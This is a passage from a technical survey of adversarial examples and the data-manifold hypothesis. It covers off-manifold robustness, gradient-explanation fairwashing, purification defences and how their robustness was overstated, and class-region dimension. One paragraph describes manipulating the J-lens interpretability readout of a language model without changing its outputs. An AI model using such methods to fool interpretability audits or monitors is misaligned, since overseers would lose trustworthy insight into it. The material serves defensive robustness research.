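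There is little direct evidence that attacks on real networks create such unusual combinations. Gorton and Lewis counted the dictionary entries that their sparse autoencoders used for clean and attacked images. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, projected gradient descent, an iterative attack, raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. In the first stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 33 to 42. This smaller increase fits the finding that attacks grow through the layers. Interference would cause such increases, but a dictionary learned from ordinary activations might need extra entries to describe any unusual activation.

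## Networks that are less sensitive off the manifold than on it

Training can also produce image classifiers that react less to steps off the data manifold than to steps along it. The first signs of this came from displaying the gradient of a classifier's output as an image. The image looks like noise for an ordinary classifier, but for an adversarially trained one it often shows the outline of the object. Repeated steps along the adversarially trained classifier's gradient can also produce a rough picture of a chosen class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute them to low sensitivity off the manifold.

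### Relative off-manifold robustness

Their definition compares two kinds of random noise at a data point x. Let u be noise with the same small variance in every direction, and let u⊥ be its normal part. A network f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

E[(f(x + u⊥) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ × E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where E stands for the average over the noise. A small ρ means that the noise affects the output mainly through its tangent part.

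For very small noise, the average squared change in the output is the noise variance times ‖g‖², where g is the gradient. The normal part of the noise contributes the same variance times ‖g⊥‖², where g⊥ is the normal part of the gradient. The smallest ρ that satisfies the definition is therefore ‖g⊥‖²/‖g‖², the share of the squared gradient that is normal to the manifold. So a network has a small ρ exactly when its gradient is close to the tangent space. Because these two properties are equivalent, neither can cause the other, and we still need to explain why robust networks should have a small ρ.

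The value of ρ also depends on the number of normal directions. If CIFAR-10 images lie on a 128-dimensional manifold, a gradient in a random direction has a ρ of about 0.96. For ρ to fall below 0.5, an average tangent direction must affect the output at least 4.8 times as much as an average normal direction.

### The gradient of an optimal classifier

One possible reason is that the most accurate possible classifier is itself less sensitive off the manifold than on it. This classifier, called Bayes-optimal, chooses the most probable class for each input. Its behaviour off the manifold is undefined, because inputs there have zero probability under every class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that it can therefore have adversarial examples outside the data. Srinivas and colleagues make its behaviour defined everywhere by assuming a slightly noisy data distribution,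 which gives every input some probability.

With two equally common classes, the optimal classifier's log-odds then have the gradient

∇ log p(x | class 1) − ∇ log p(x | class 2).

Anything the two classes have in common cancels. Suppose both classes lie near the same flat subspace, with the same noise variance σ² around it. At a displacement z from the subspace, both terms have the same component normal to it, −z/σ², so their difference is tangent to the subspace. The background of a photograph also cancels if it is unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues call such parts of an image the distractor and the rest the signal. They conclude that an optimal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, which excludes even tangent directions that change only the distractor.

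The proof assumes that each class's term is tangent to the data manifold, which may not hold. In the PLANES dataset, the classes are two parallel sheets, so moving from one to the other requires moving along a normal. With equal noise around both sheets, the optimal gradient is exactly normal to them, so ρ is 1. The boundary is halfway between the sheets, as far from the data as possible. A classifier can therefore be as robust as the data allow without meeting the definition of off-manifold robustness.

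Optimal classifiers can also be fragile. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a collection of flat, low-dimensional pieces with a little noise around them. They prove that if the noise is very small and equal for both classes, the optimal classifier is robust to nearly all perturbations shorter than half the distance between the classes. But if one class has far less noise than the other in some direction, the optimal boundary can come very close to that class.

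For example, suppose the first class has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one normal direction and the second has a standard deviation of 1. If nothing else distinguishes the classes, a point at the centre of this direction is 100 times as likely to belong to the first class. A step of 0.031 makes the second class more likely. Even if the other coordinates favour the first class by a million to one, a step of 0.061 makes the second class more likely.

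To test this on images, Richardson and Weiss fitted such models to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled 15 artificial datasets for which they could compute the optimal classifier. To make the optimal classifier confuse male and female faces, attacks needed an average length of 3.3 with equal noise, but only 0.9 with unequal noise. Attacks shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible on the face images.

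On all 15 equal-noise datasets, where a robust solution existed, convolutional networks were highly accurate but fragile, and training on up to a million images did not help. When the task was to detect smiles, the optimal classifier withstood attacks with an average length of 3.14, compared with only 0.86 for the network. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, an older method that looks for a wide margin between classes, reached 2.23. Near-optimal accuracy is therefore not enough to make a network insensitive off the manifold.

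### What a robustness penalty removes first

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that training with a gradient-norm penalty can reduce sensitivity mainly in the normal directions, even though the penalty treats all directions alike. The penalty adds λ‖g‖² to the loss, and ‖g‖² is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. The network needs some tangent slope to tell the classes apart, so shrinking the tangent part too far raises the classification loss. If the data lie exactly on the manifold, shrinking the normal part does not affect that loss. Weight decay similarly acts mainly in subspaces where the loss is flat.

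For the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the logistic loss, any positive λ makes w₂ = 0 the best choice. With λ = 0.1, the best w₁ is about 1.2, which gives a clear difference between the two scores. With λ = 10, the best w₁ is about 0.025, and the loss is close to that of a guess. A moderate penalty removes the unnecessary sensitivity, but a very strong one also removes the sensitivity that classification needs.

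Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 using a gradient-norm penalty, randomised smoothing (here, training on images with added random noise) or Euclidean adversarial training, and varied the strength of each method. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder that had a 128-dimensional code. They then projected random noise onto the tangent or the normal directions and measured how far the network's output moved for a perturbation of fixed length.

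The results were similar for all three methods. As the strength increased, sensitivity to normal noise fell first, while sensitivity to tangent noise stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, tangent sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell with it. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity to random noise | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than on it | High | Looks like noise |
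| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold, little changed on it | High | Perceptually aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low both on and off the manifold | Falls steeply | Less aligned again |

Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to normal noise than to tangent noise of the same length. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 attacks of Shamir and colleagues, who also used a 128-number code. Their average attack lengths imply that a typical normal direction had about 30% more effect than a typical tangent direction.

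The experiment's standard is weaker than requiring a small ρ. Both kinds of noise had the same length, so the two sensitivities are equal when an average normal direction affects the output as much as an average tangent direction. At that point ρ is still about 0.96, and an attacker who combines all the normal directions can change the output 4.8 times as much as one confined to the tangent directions. A network can therefore enter the Bayes-aligned regime while most of its gradient is normal to the manifold.

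### Are the aligned gradients close to optimal?

Because nobody can compute the optimal classifier for real photographs, Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradient with the gradient of the log density of images, which they estimated with a diffusion model. Such a model removes noise from images, and the change it makes to a noisy image points towards more probable images. They measured the visual similarity of the two gradients with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in another network. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was highest at intermediate robustness. On ImageNet it rose with robustness, but on a version with 64 by 64 pixels it fell again for excessively robust networks.

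This shows that the gradients start to resemble pictures in the middle regime, but it is weaker evidence that the networks approach the optimal classifier. The comparison used class scores before softmax, the step that converts them to probabilities. Adding any function c(x) to all the class scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of c to the gradient of every score. The scores of an optimal classifier could therefore have almost any gradient, even along the manifold. If the gradients match the image density, the cause must be something in robust training other than correct classification.

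Accuracy is another reason for doubt. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with the usual limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 91.8% to 80.7%. An optimal classifier has the highest possible accuracy, so in this respect the more robust network was further from optimal.

In a smaller experiment, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the digit (the signal) or the letter (the distractor). An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. The images show directly which pixels matter, so the result does not depend on an estimated manifold.

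Gradients that follow the manifold may also make a network reveal more about its training images. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that reconstruction attacks succeed more often when a model's loss gradients align with the surface of images a generator can produce. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) finds that reconstruction success closely tracks adversarial robustness across many defences and training methods.

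### Explanations that change while the outputs stay the same

People often use gradients to explain a classifier's decision, by displaying which inputs would change it most. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that someone who controls the model can manipulate such explanations almost at will. In the flat case, write an input as a position t on the data subspace and a displacement z from it. If the original classifier computes f(t) on the data, the function

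F(t, z) = f(t) + v(t)·z

gives the same output for every data point, because z is zero there. Its gradient in the normal directions is v(t), which we can choose freely. Anders and colleagues extend this construction to curved manifolds by combining local versions of it.

When the manifold has few dimensions, nearly the whole explanation can be chosen freely. After rescaling the gradients, Anders and colleagues can match any target picture with a mean squared error of at most the manifold's dimension divided by the dimension of the input space. For CIFAR-10, this bound is less than 0.01, using Pope and colleagues' upper estimate of 26 dimensions for the manifold.

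Their simplest example is a bank that bases loans mainly on gender, with a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. If taxes are always 40% of income, it can add

1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

to the score without changing any real decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanation suggests that the decision depends on finances.

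The new gradient still correctly describes the function's slope. Understating taxes by 0.01 raises the score by 10. But that slope does not explain decisions about real applicants, whose taxes and income always change together. An auditor could discover the manipulation by testing inconsistent applications, which lie off the data manifold.

In their image experiments, Anders and colleagues retrained networks to keep their outputs but produce explanations shaped like the number 42. The explanations closely matched the target on new images too, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One retrained network gave manipulated explanations under three gradient-based explanation methods at once.

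The proposed remedy is to remove the part of each explanation that is normal to the manifold. Two classifiers with the same outputs on the manifold must have the same tangent gradients, so in theory this manipulation then has no effect. In practice, the tangent space has to be estimated. Fitting a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours was enough for MNIST and a dataset of clothing images, but CIFAR-10 needed an autoencoder and about 48 hours on four GPUs. The projected explanations were less noisy and changed much less, even when the attacker trained a network specifically to manipulate them.

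Explanation methods that do not use gradients can have the same weakness. LIME and SHAP estimate the importance of each input from the model's outputs on altered copies of an example, and many of these copies lie off the manifold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but produces harmless outputs on the altered copies. It recommends querying the model only on the data manifold.

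Robust training partly constrains the component of a network's gradient that is normal to the data manifold. If that component is only a small share of the gradient, it can't dominate a gradient-based explanation. But two networks giving identical outputs on real data is no evidence that the component is small in either one, so an auditor has to measure it.

### Normal components that carry information

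In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) found that the normal part of the Jacobian can be more useful than the tangent part in trained language models. They studied the J-lens, a tool for reading which words a model's hidden activations make more likely. It averages the Jacobian from one layer to the last over many texts and applies the average to a particular activation. They proved that the normal part of this average can take almost any value without changing the network's output on the activation manifold.

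The manipulation also worked on LLaMA-3.2 3B, a small language model, with a sentence about fruit flies liking a banana. A small added component moved "toaster" to first place in the lens's readout and "banana" down to 83rd. The model's most likely continuation stayed the same, and its output probabilities hardly changed.

Mackey and colleagues found that removing the normal part of the lens made it substantially worse, although the previous result might suggest that this would improve it. They tested three language models on tasks such as finding an intermediate step in a calculation or the intended word behind a typing error. Much of the useful information was in the normal part.

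The theorem and the experiments are compatible because the theorem covers every function with the same outputs, while the experiments cover only networks produced by ordinary training. Mackey and colleagues point out that regularisation and limited capacity restrict what a network does off the manifold. The same weights also process many activations. A direction that is normal to the manifold at one activation may be tangent at another, so training on the second can shape the response at the first. The normal part can therefore be informative in a network that nobody has manipulated, though this is not guaranteed.

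Averaging also explains some of the difference from Anders and colleagues, who removed the normal part one input at a time. If an output rises along one part of the manifold and falls along another, the two tangent slopes cancel in the average. Mackey and colleagues found that the tangent part cancelled more in later layers, where most of the readable information was. Errors in estimating the tangent lens may also explain some of its poor performance, since it improved noticeably on one model as they used more text.

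### When tangent sensitivity sets the limit

If a network lost all its normal sensitivity, attacks along the manifold would remain. We can estimate how much protection this would give by treating the score as linear near an image. Let T be the length of the shortest successful attack in tangent directions, and N the length of the shortest in normal directions. The shortest unrestricted attack then has a length L given by

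1/L² = 1/T² + 1/N².

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Shamir and colleagues, T averaged 1.87 and N about 0.30, so L was also about 0.30. Halving the normal sensitivity would double N and raise L to about 0.58, slightly above RobustBench's Euclidean limit of 0.5. Tangent sensitivity would matter more than normal sensitivity only once normal sensitivity fell below about a sixth of its original value. Even with no normal sensitivity, L could not exceed 1.87.

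By this estimate, reducing normal sensitivity would protect a typical image against the usual short attacks, but tangent sensitivity would limit protection against longer ones. The estimate uses averages, so it may not hold for images closer to the boundary, and robust training may also change T. The true T may be larger because the estimated tangent directions probably include some that leave the true manifold.

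The evidence that adversarially trained networks have reached this limit is only indirect. Xiao and colleagues could fool them by changing an image generator's latent code, but this sometimes changed the picture a great deal. They also found that ordinary attacks on these networks increased the variance of the images in the lowest-variance directions but not in the highest. Random noise would have a similar effect, because a small addition is most noticeable where variance was low. A better test would repeat Shamir and colleagues' measurements of T and N on networks from each of the three regimes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses a different measure and associates greater robustness with lower-dimensional class regions.

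Removing normal sensitivity can also reduce accuracy if "normal" means any direction in which the data vary little. In Haldar and colleagues' example of birds and insects, a threshold on wing length alone classifies at most three of the four animals correctly. A robustness penalty strong enough to suppress the beak feature would therefore cause errors on real data.

Tangent sensitivity can't disappear either. If a path of length δ along the manifold connects two classes, and the score has to change from 1 to −1 along it, the slope must be at least 2/δ somewhere on the path. A collapsed network can be flat at every training image, but only if the score changes more steeply between them. Reducing the slope everywhere eventually makes the classes indistinguishable, as in the regime of excessive robustness.

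Training that flattens the score everywhere makes a network more robust along the manifold but less accurate. More training data can improve both, as in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, because it corrects where the score changes, moving the decision boundary to a better place on the manifold.

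## Defences that move an input back to the data manifold

Adversarial purification changes a classifier's input and leaves the classifier as it is, whereas robust training changes the classifier so that it reacts less to steps off the data manifold. A generative model trained on ordinary images replaces each incoming image with a similar one on or near the manifold, and the classifier labels the replacement. This also tests the off-manifold explanation of adversarial examples, because moving the image back should undo attacks if they work by leaving the manifold.

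### What an exact projection would remove

Suppose the data lie in a flat subspace and an attack adds t + v to an image x, where t is tangent to the subspace and v is normal to it. The nearest point in the subspace is x + t, so projection removes v and keeps t. Shamir and colleagues found that tangent attacks had to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones. If the off-manifold explanation is right, attacks should therefore have to be several times longer to succeed against purification, but purification should not stop them altogether.

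If the manifold is curved or has several pieces, projection can also move a perturbed input to a different point from the original. In the PLANES dataset, the two classes are parallel sheets 2 apart. After a perpendicular step of 0.9 toward the other sheet, projection restores the original point, but after a step of 1.1 it puts the point on the wrong sheet.

### Autoencoders and image generators

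Meng and Chen (2017) argue in *MagNet* that classifiers fail off the data manifold both because they cannot reject inputs far from it and because they generalise poorly to inputs just off it. MagNet therefore has a detector and a reformer. The detector rejects an input if an autoencoder reconstructs it badly, or if the reconstruction changes the classifier's output probabilities too much. The reformer passes the remaining inputs through an autoencoder and gives the result to the classifier.

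MagNet was more than 99% accurate on nine of ten MNIST attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Its accuracy was 0% when the attacker also knew the reformer, and Meng and Chen raised this to 80% by choosing at random among several autoencoders. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then fooled MagNet on at least 99% of images without knowing its parameters. They only had to increase the average perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

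These factors of about 1.4 and 1.5 are far below those predicted, but MagNet's autoencoders only poorly approximate a projection onto the data manifold. The narrowest layer of the MNIST reformer has 588 activations for an image of 784 pixels, and the hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 version are as large as the image. The autoencoders' outputs can therefore vary in many directions off the manifold.

Carlini and Wagner also fooled APE-GAN, a similar defence, on every image they tried. APE-GAN's purified images were on average 35% farther from the originals than the attacked images were. The purifier had enlarged the perturbation, which projection onto a flat subspace can never do, so the purifier was itself a sensitive network.

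Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network. This consists of a generator, which turns a short code z into an image G(z), and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones and so provides the generator's training signal. To purify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the code that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖².

Defense-GAN searches for a generated image close to the input, taking 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes, and the classifier labels the closest image found. Every output lies on the generator's surface, so this is much closer to a real projection. Samangouei and colleagues reported 92% to 99% accuracy on MNIST against attackers who knew the whole system.

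One of their experiments suggests a weakness: with too many search steps, accuracy under attack fell because the reconstruction started to include parts of the adversarial perturbation. Projection onto the data manifold would remove the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the manifold, however long the search lasted. The set of images the generator can produce must therefore pass closer to some attacked images than the data manifold should.

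Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, and always found them. On average, these were only 1.46 times as far from the original image as adversarial examples for the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave them unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. Defense-GAN resisted them only because its search for the nearest generated image is inexact, so it replaced them with different images. Another attack reduced its accuracy to 55%, though with perturbations of up to about 4.0, compared with an average of 1.45 for the undefended classifier.

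A generator can produce images that are not on the data manifold. Because the generator is continuous and its codes form a connected set, its images also form a connected set. A path through them from a 3 to an 8 can pass through shapes that nobody would write, and even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere along it. Training a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

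### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, purifies images with a diffusion model. It first adds noise to the attacked image xₐ:

x(t*) = √α xₐ + √(1 − α) ε.

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The setting t* controls the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little new noise. The classifier labels the final image.

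Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also prove that the distance between the purified and the clean image is at most the length of the attack plus terms that grow with the diffusion time t*. This bound is smallest when t* is zero, which means no purification, so it reflects the damage noise does to the image but not how well it removes the attack.

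In their CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* against maximum-norm attacks was 0.075. *ADBM* (2024) used a stronger evaluation and also found that clean accuracy fell steadily with more noise, but that robustness kept rising.

With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise has a total length of about 9, five times that of the longest attack within the 8/255 limit. But along the attack's own direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, while the attack can be 1.7 long. The noise does not hide a strong attack, so the denoising network has to remove the attack's pattern.

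Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, DiffPure reached 41% to 44% depending on the classifier. It also seemed to protect against unfamiliar attacks. Under small geometric distortions it kept 55% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained only against maximum-norm attacks.

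### Why the early results were too high

A gradient-based attack on a purified classifier needs the derivative of the whole system, including the purifier. That derivative is difficult to compute through hundreds of search or denoising steps because it may vanish, explode or require too much memory. Random noise also changes the derivative from one run to the next. The attack then fails because its gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues call these problems obfuscated gradients, and found them in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference.

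An attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation is a warning sign, because a large enough perturbation can turn any image into one of another class. In Samangouei and colleagues' tests, an attack with no such limit succeeded on at most 30% of images.

Nie and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole of DiffPure, but their numerical method turned out to be inaccurate. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) ran the same attack with two ways of calculating the gradient, and DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the original method and 46.84% with a more direct one. Even with the more direct method, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, because AutoAttack is poorly suited to randomised defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* reported 46.88% and 45.83% from their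 own evaluations, so the corrected figure does not depend on one team's method.

The table includes two related defences: PixelDefend, which uses a generator that predicts images pixel by pixel, and GDMP, which uses a diffusion model.

| Defence | Dataset | Early accuracy under attack | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | Over 99% on nine of ten attacks | About 1% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92–99% | 55% |
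| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76% | 24% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71% | 46–47% |

The MNIST rows are only loosely comparable, because the earlier and later attacks had different size limits and MagNet's early result assumed that the attacker did not know the defence.

Diffusion purification is still well behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the best model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports 44.23% robust accuracy under the 4/255 limit, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best for purification. The method achieves this by adding more noise during both noising and denoising, with a correction that keeps the result close to the original image. Nguyen and Ta say their method does not depend on obfuscated gradients, but they measured its accuracy with AutoAttack, which overstated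 DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points.

### How much of the robustness comes from moving the image back

Purification does not usually restore the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of average length 1.08. After purification, the images were 3.64 from the originals. As a group, they resembled clean images more closely than before purification, but across purification methods and noise levels, closer resemblance did not consistently mean greater robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often suppress or redirect it.

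Most of the displacement comes from the purifier's random noise. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly with different noise, the results lay on average 3.28 from their centre. They then fixed the noise and purified many randomly perturbed copies of an image. The copies lay about 1.00 from their centre before purification and 0.24 afterwards. With fixed noise, the purifier compresses a neighbourhood of images into a small cluster, as a projection would, but the cluster lies away from the original neighbourhood.

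Liu and Wei attribute the measured robustness partly to this compression and partly to randomness, which makes it hard to find one perturbation that works for every draw of noise. They cite an evaluation in which the attacker knew the noise in advance and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%. About 30 of its 47 percentage points of accuracy therefore seem to depend on the noise being unpredictable. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues had already reported that accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they made the denoising step deterministic.

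*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) found a similar result for speech. Robustness differed only slightly between a full diffusion purifier and one that added noise without removing it. Adding noise moves a recording away from the data, so the robustness it provides can't come from a return to the manifold.

A real system can draw new noise for every input, so randomness does provide some protection. But Liu and Wei found that even attacks that average over many draws miss the most effective perturbations, so a better attack could lower the 47% further.

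The compression fits the off-manifold explanation quite well. Projection onto a flat surface of 180 dimensions would shorten a random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions to √(180/3,072), or 0.24, of its length. If the classifier's gradient has no special alignment with that surface, an attack would need a length of about 1.25, roughly four times the 0.30 that Shamir and colleagues measured without a purifier. That is above the Euclidean limit of 0.5 but below the 1.7 that the 8/255 limit allows. Consistent with this, Lee and Kim measured 79% accuracy for DiffPure at the Euclidean limit and 47% at 8/255. The calculation is rough because it combines results from different networks and ignores how randomness contributes to both accuracies.

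### Why generative models contract normal perturbations

Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, prove that a related kind of generative model contracts perturbations in the normal directions. Flow matching trains a network to move a random starting point x₀ to a data point x₁ along the straight path

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

as t goes from 0 to 1. At each moment, the velocity is the difference between the predicted endpoint and the current position, divided by the remaining time 1 − t.

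Suppose we slightly perturb a point on this path at time s. If the perturbation is normal to the manifold at x₁, the predicted endpoint stays the same to first order, so the flow gradually removes the perturbation. By time t, it has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − t)/(1 − s).

For s = 0.75 and t = 0.99, only 4% of the off-manifold perturbation remains. A tangent perturbation, however, changes the predicted endpoint and persists to the end of the path. The theorem assumes a smooth manifold, very small perturbations and a pairing of starting points with data points that minimises the average squared distance between them. In practice, networks learn from approximate pairings within small batches. In tests on a circle, larger batches brought the measured contraction closer to the theory.

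To test this on MNIST, Fukumizu and colleagues moved starting points by a distance of 2 in random directions and ran the flow until t = 0.99. The outputs were still valid digits and differed mainly along the edges of the strokes. Only 24 of the 784 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance of these differences. When they applied the perturbation at t = 0.75, which left less time for contraction, 181 dimensions were needed.

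The 24 dimensions are not a reliable estimate of the MNIST manifold's dimension. A flow from random noise to data also has to shrink tangent directions in which the digits vary little, and which hardly contribute to the variance. Near the end of the path, the derivatives of the learned flow suggested about 100 tangent directions.

On CIFAR-10, moving the starting point by about 0.55 in a random direction hardly changed the generated image. A step of the same length in one of the most sensitive directions could change the shape of an aeroplane or the front of a car. A purifier with this geometry would remove most random noise, but an attacker could choose a direction it preserves. However, the experiments perturbed the starting points of generated images and did not test the flow as a defence.

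### Why attacks on purified classifiers still succeed

Purification can fail because the purifier is itself sensitive to perturbations, because it produces an image of the wrong class, or because the attack lies along the manifold and survives purification. The evidence varies by type of purifier.

Purified images that land in the wrong class seem to explain little of the accuracy DiffPure loses under attack. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 89% to 90%, whereas comparable classifiers without a purifier reach about 95%. Purification therefore lowers accuracy by around five points without an attack, and the attack lowers it by more than forty further points. A strong attack might push more purified images into the wrong class, but only if it moves the original image most of the way there.

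Direct evidence shows that autoencoder and APE-GAN purifiers are sensitive to perturbations. The 35% increase in distance shows that APE-GAN amplified the attack. The evidence for diffusion models is less clear. They strongly shrink random perturbations, but an attacker chooses the direction deliberately, and a network can shrink perturbations in nearly all directions while stretching them in a few.

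On-manifold attacks are the best-supported explanation for Defense-GAN's failures, if "manifold" means the generator's surface. They are also a plausible explanation for the failures of diffusion-based defences, because Liu and Wei's analysis and the flow-matching theorem both imply that perturbations tangent to the manifold survive. But neither result shows that the attacks that defeat DiffPure are mainly tangent.

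One could test whether the purifier amplifies the attack by purifying a clean image and its attacked copy with the same noise, then comparing the distance between them before and after. A larger distance afterwards would mean that the purifier had amplified the attack. A smaller distance, with both results still showing the original object, would mean that the classifier was reacting to what remained of the attack. The remainder could still include a component normal to the data manifold, since no purifier projects exactly onto the manifold.

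## The dimension of the region a network assigns to each class

Attacks and purifiers start from a particular image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli instead study all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that look like noise to a person. They find that in an ordinary network this set extends in nearly every dimension of the input space, whereas photographs of the class vary in only about 20 dimensions. They propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples, because if a network's "cat" inputs fill the space, some of them must be close to any picture of a dog.

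Salvatore and colleagues call the set a perceptual manifold. "Class region" is a clearer name here, because most of the set may be far from any data. For a class c, it contains every input x with pixel values between 0 and 1 for which

p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class.

### Sampling a region and estimating its dimension

To sample a class region, they start from a noise image, with every colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly step in the direction that most increases the class's log probability, moving any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collect a million samples per class and estimate the dimension in two ways.

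The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal components, where D is the ambient dimension:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. Large variances affect the ratio much more than small ones, so one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1 together give a ratio of about 4.

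The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of a set from samples. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. This ratio exceeds a number μ ≥ 1 with probability μ^(−d), so its median is 2 on a curve, about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and about 1.0014 in 500. In high dimensions, the method needs a sample exponentially large in d and otherwise underestimates d. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their high estimates as lower bounds.

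| Inputs | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP region for "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
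| CLIP regions, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 94.78% accurate on clean images and had no robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a participation ratio of over 130,000.

CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar representations, so its regions need a different definition. Salvatore and colleagues include every input whose representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with that of a text prompt. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25, so the regions leave out typical photographs of the thing described. The prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave a region of the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

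### Eighteen networks with different robustness

If high-dimensional class regions cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio, averaged over the ten classes, fell from about 3,060 in the ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones. The nearest-neighbour estimate fell to about 150. None of the networks was trained to have low-dimensional regions. The participation ratio also fell with robustness among ImageNet networks.

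The dimension varied widely between the classes of a single network, and only the lowest-dimensional regions gave recognisable samples. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples resembled a horse, a dog and a deer in regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60.04% robust accuracy gave recognisable dogs and horses at ratios of around 300. In a third network, with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample looked like noise.

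The starting noise image also had to change more for a more robust network to reach 90% confidence. The squared distance between the starting image and the final sample was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. For comparison, the average squared distance between two independent noise images is 3,072/6 = 512.

### The distance to an ellipsoid

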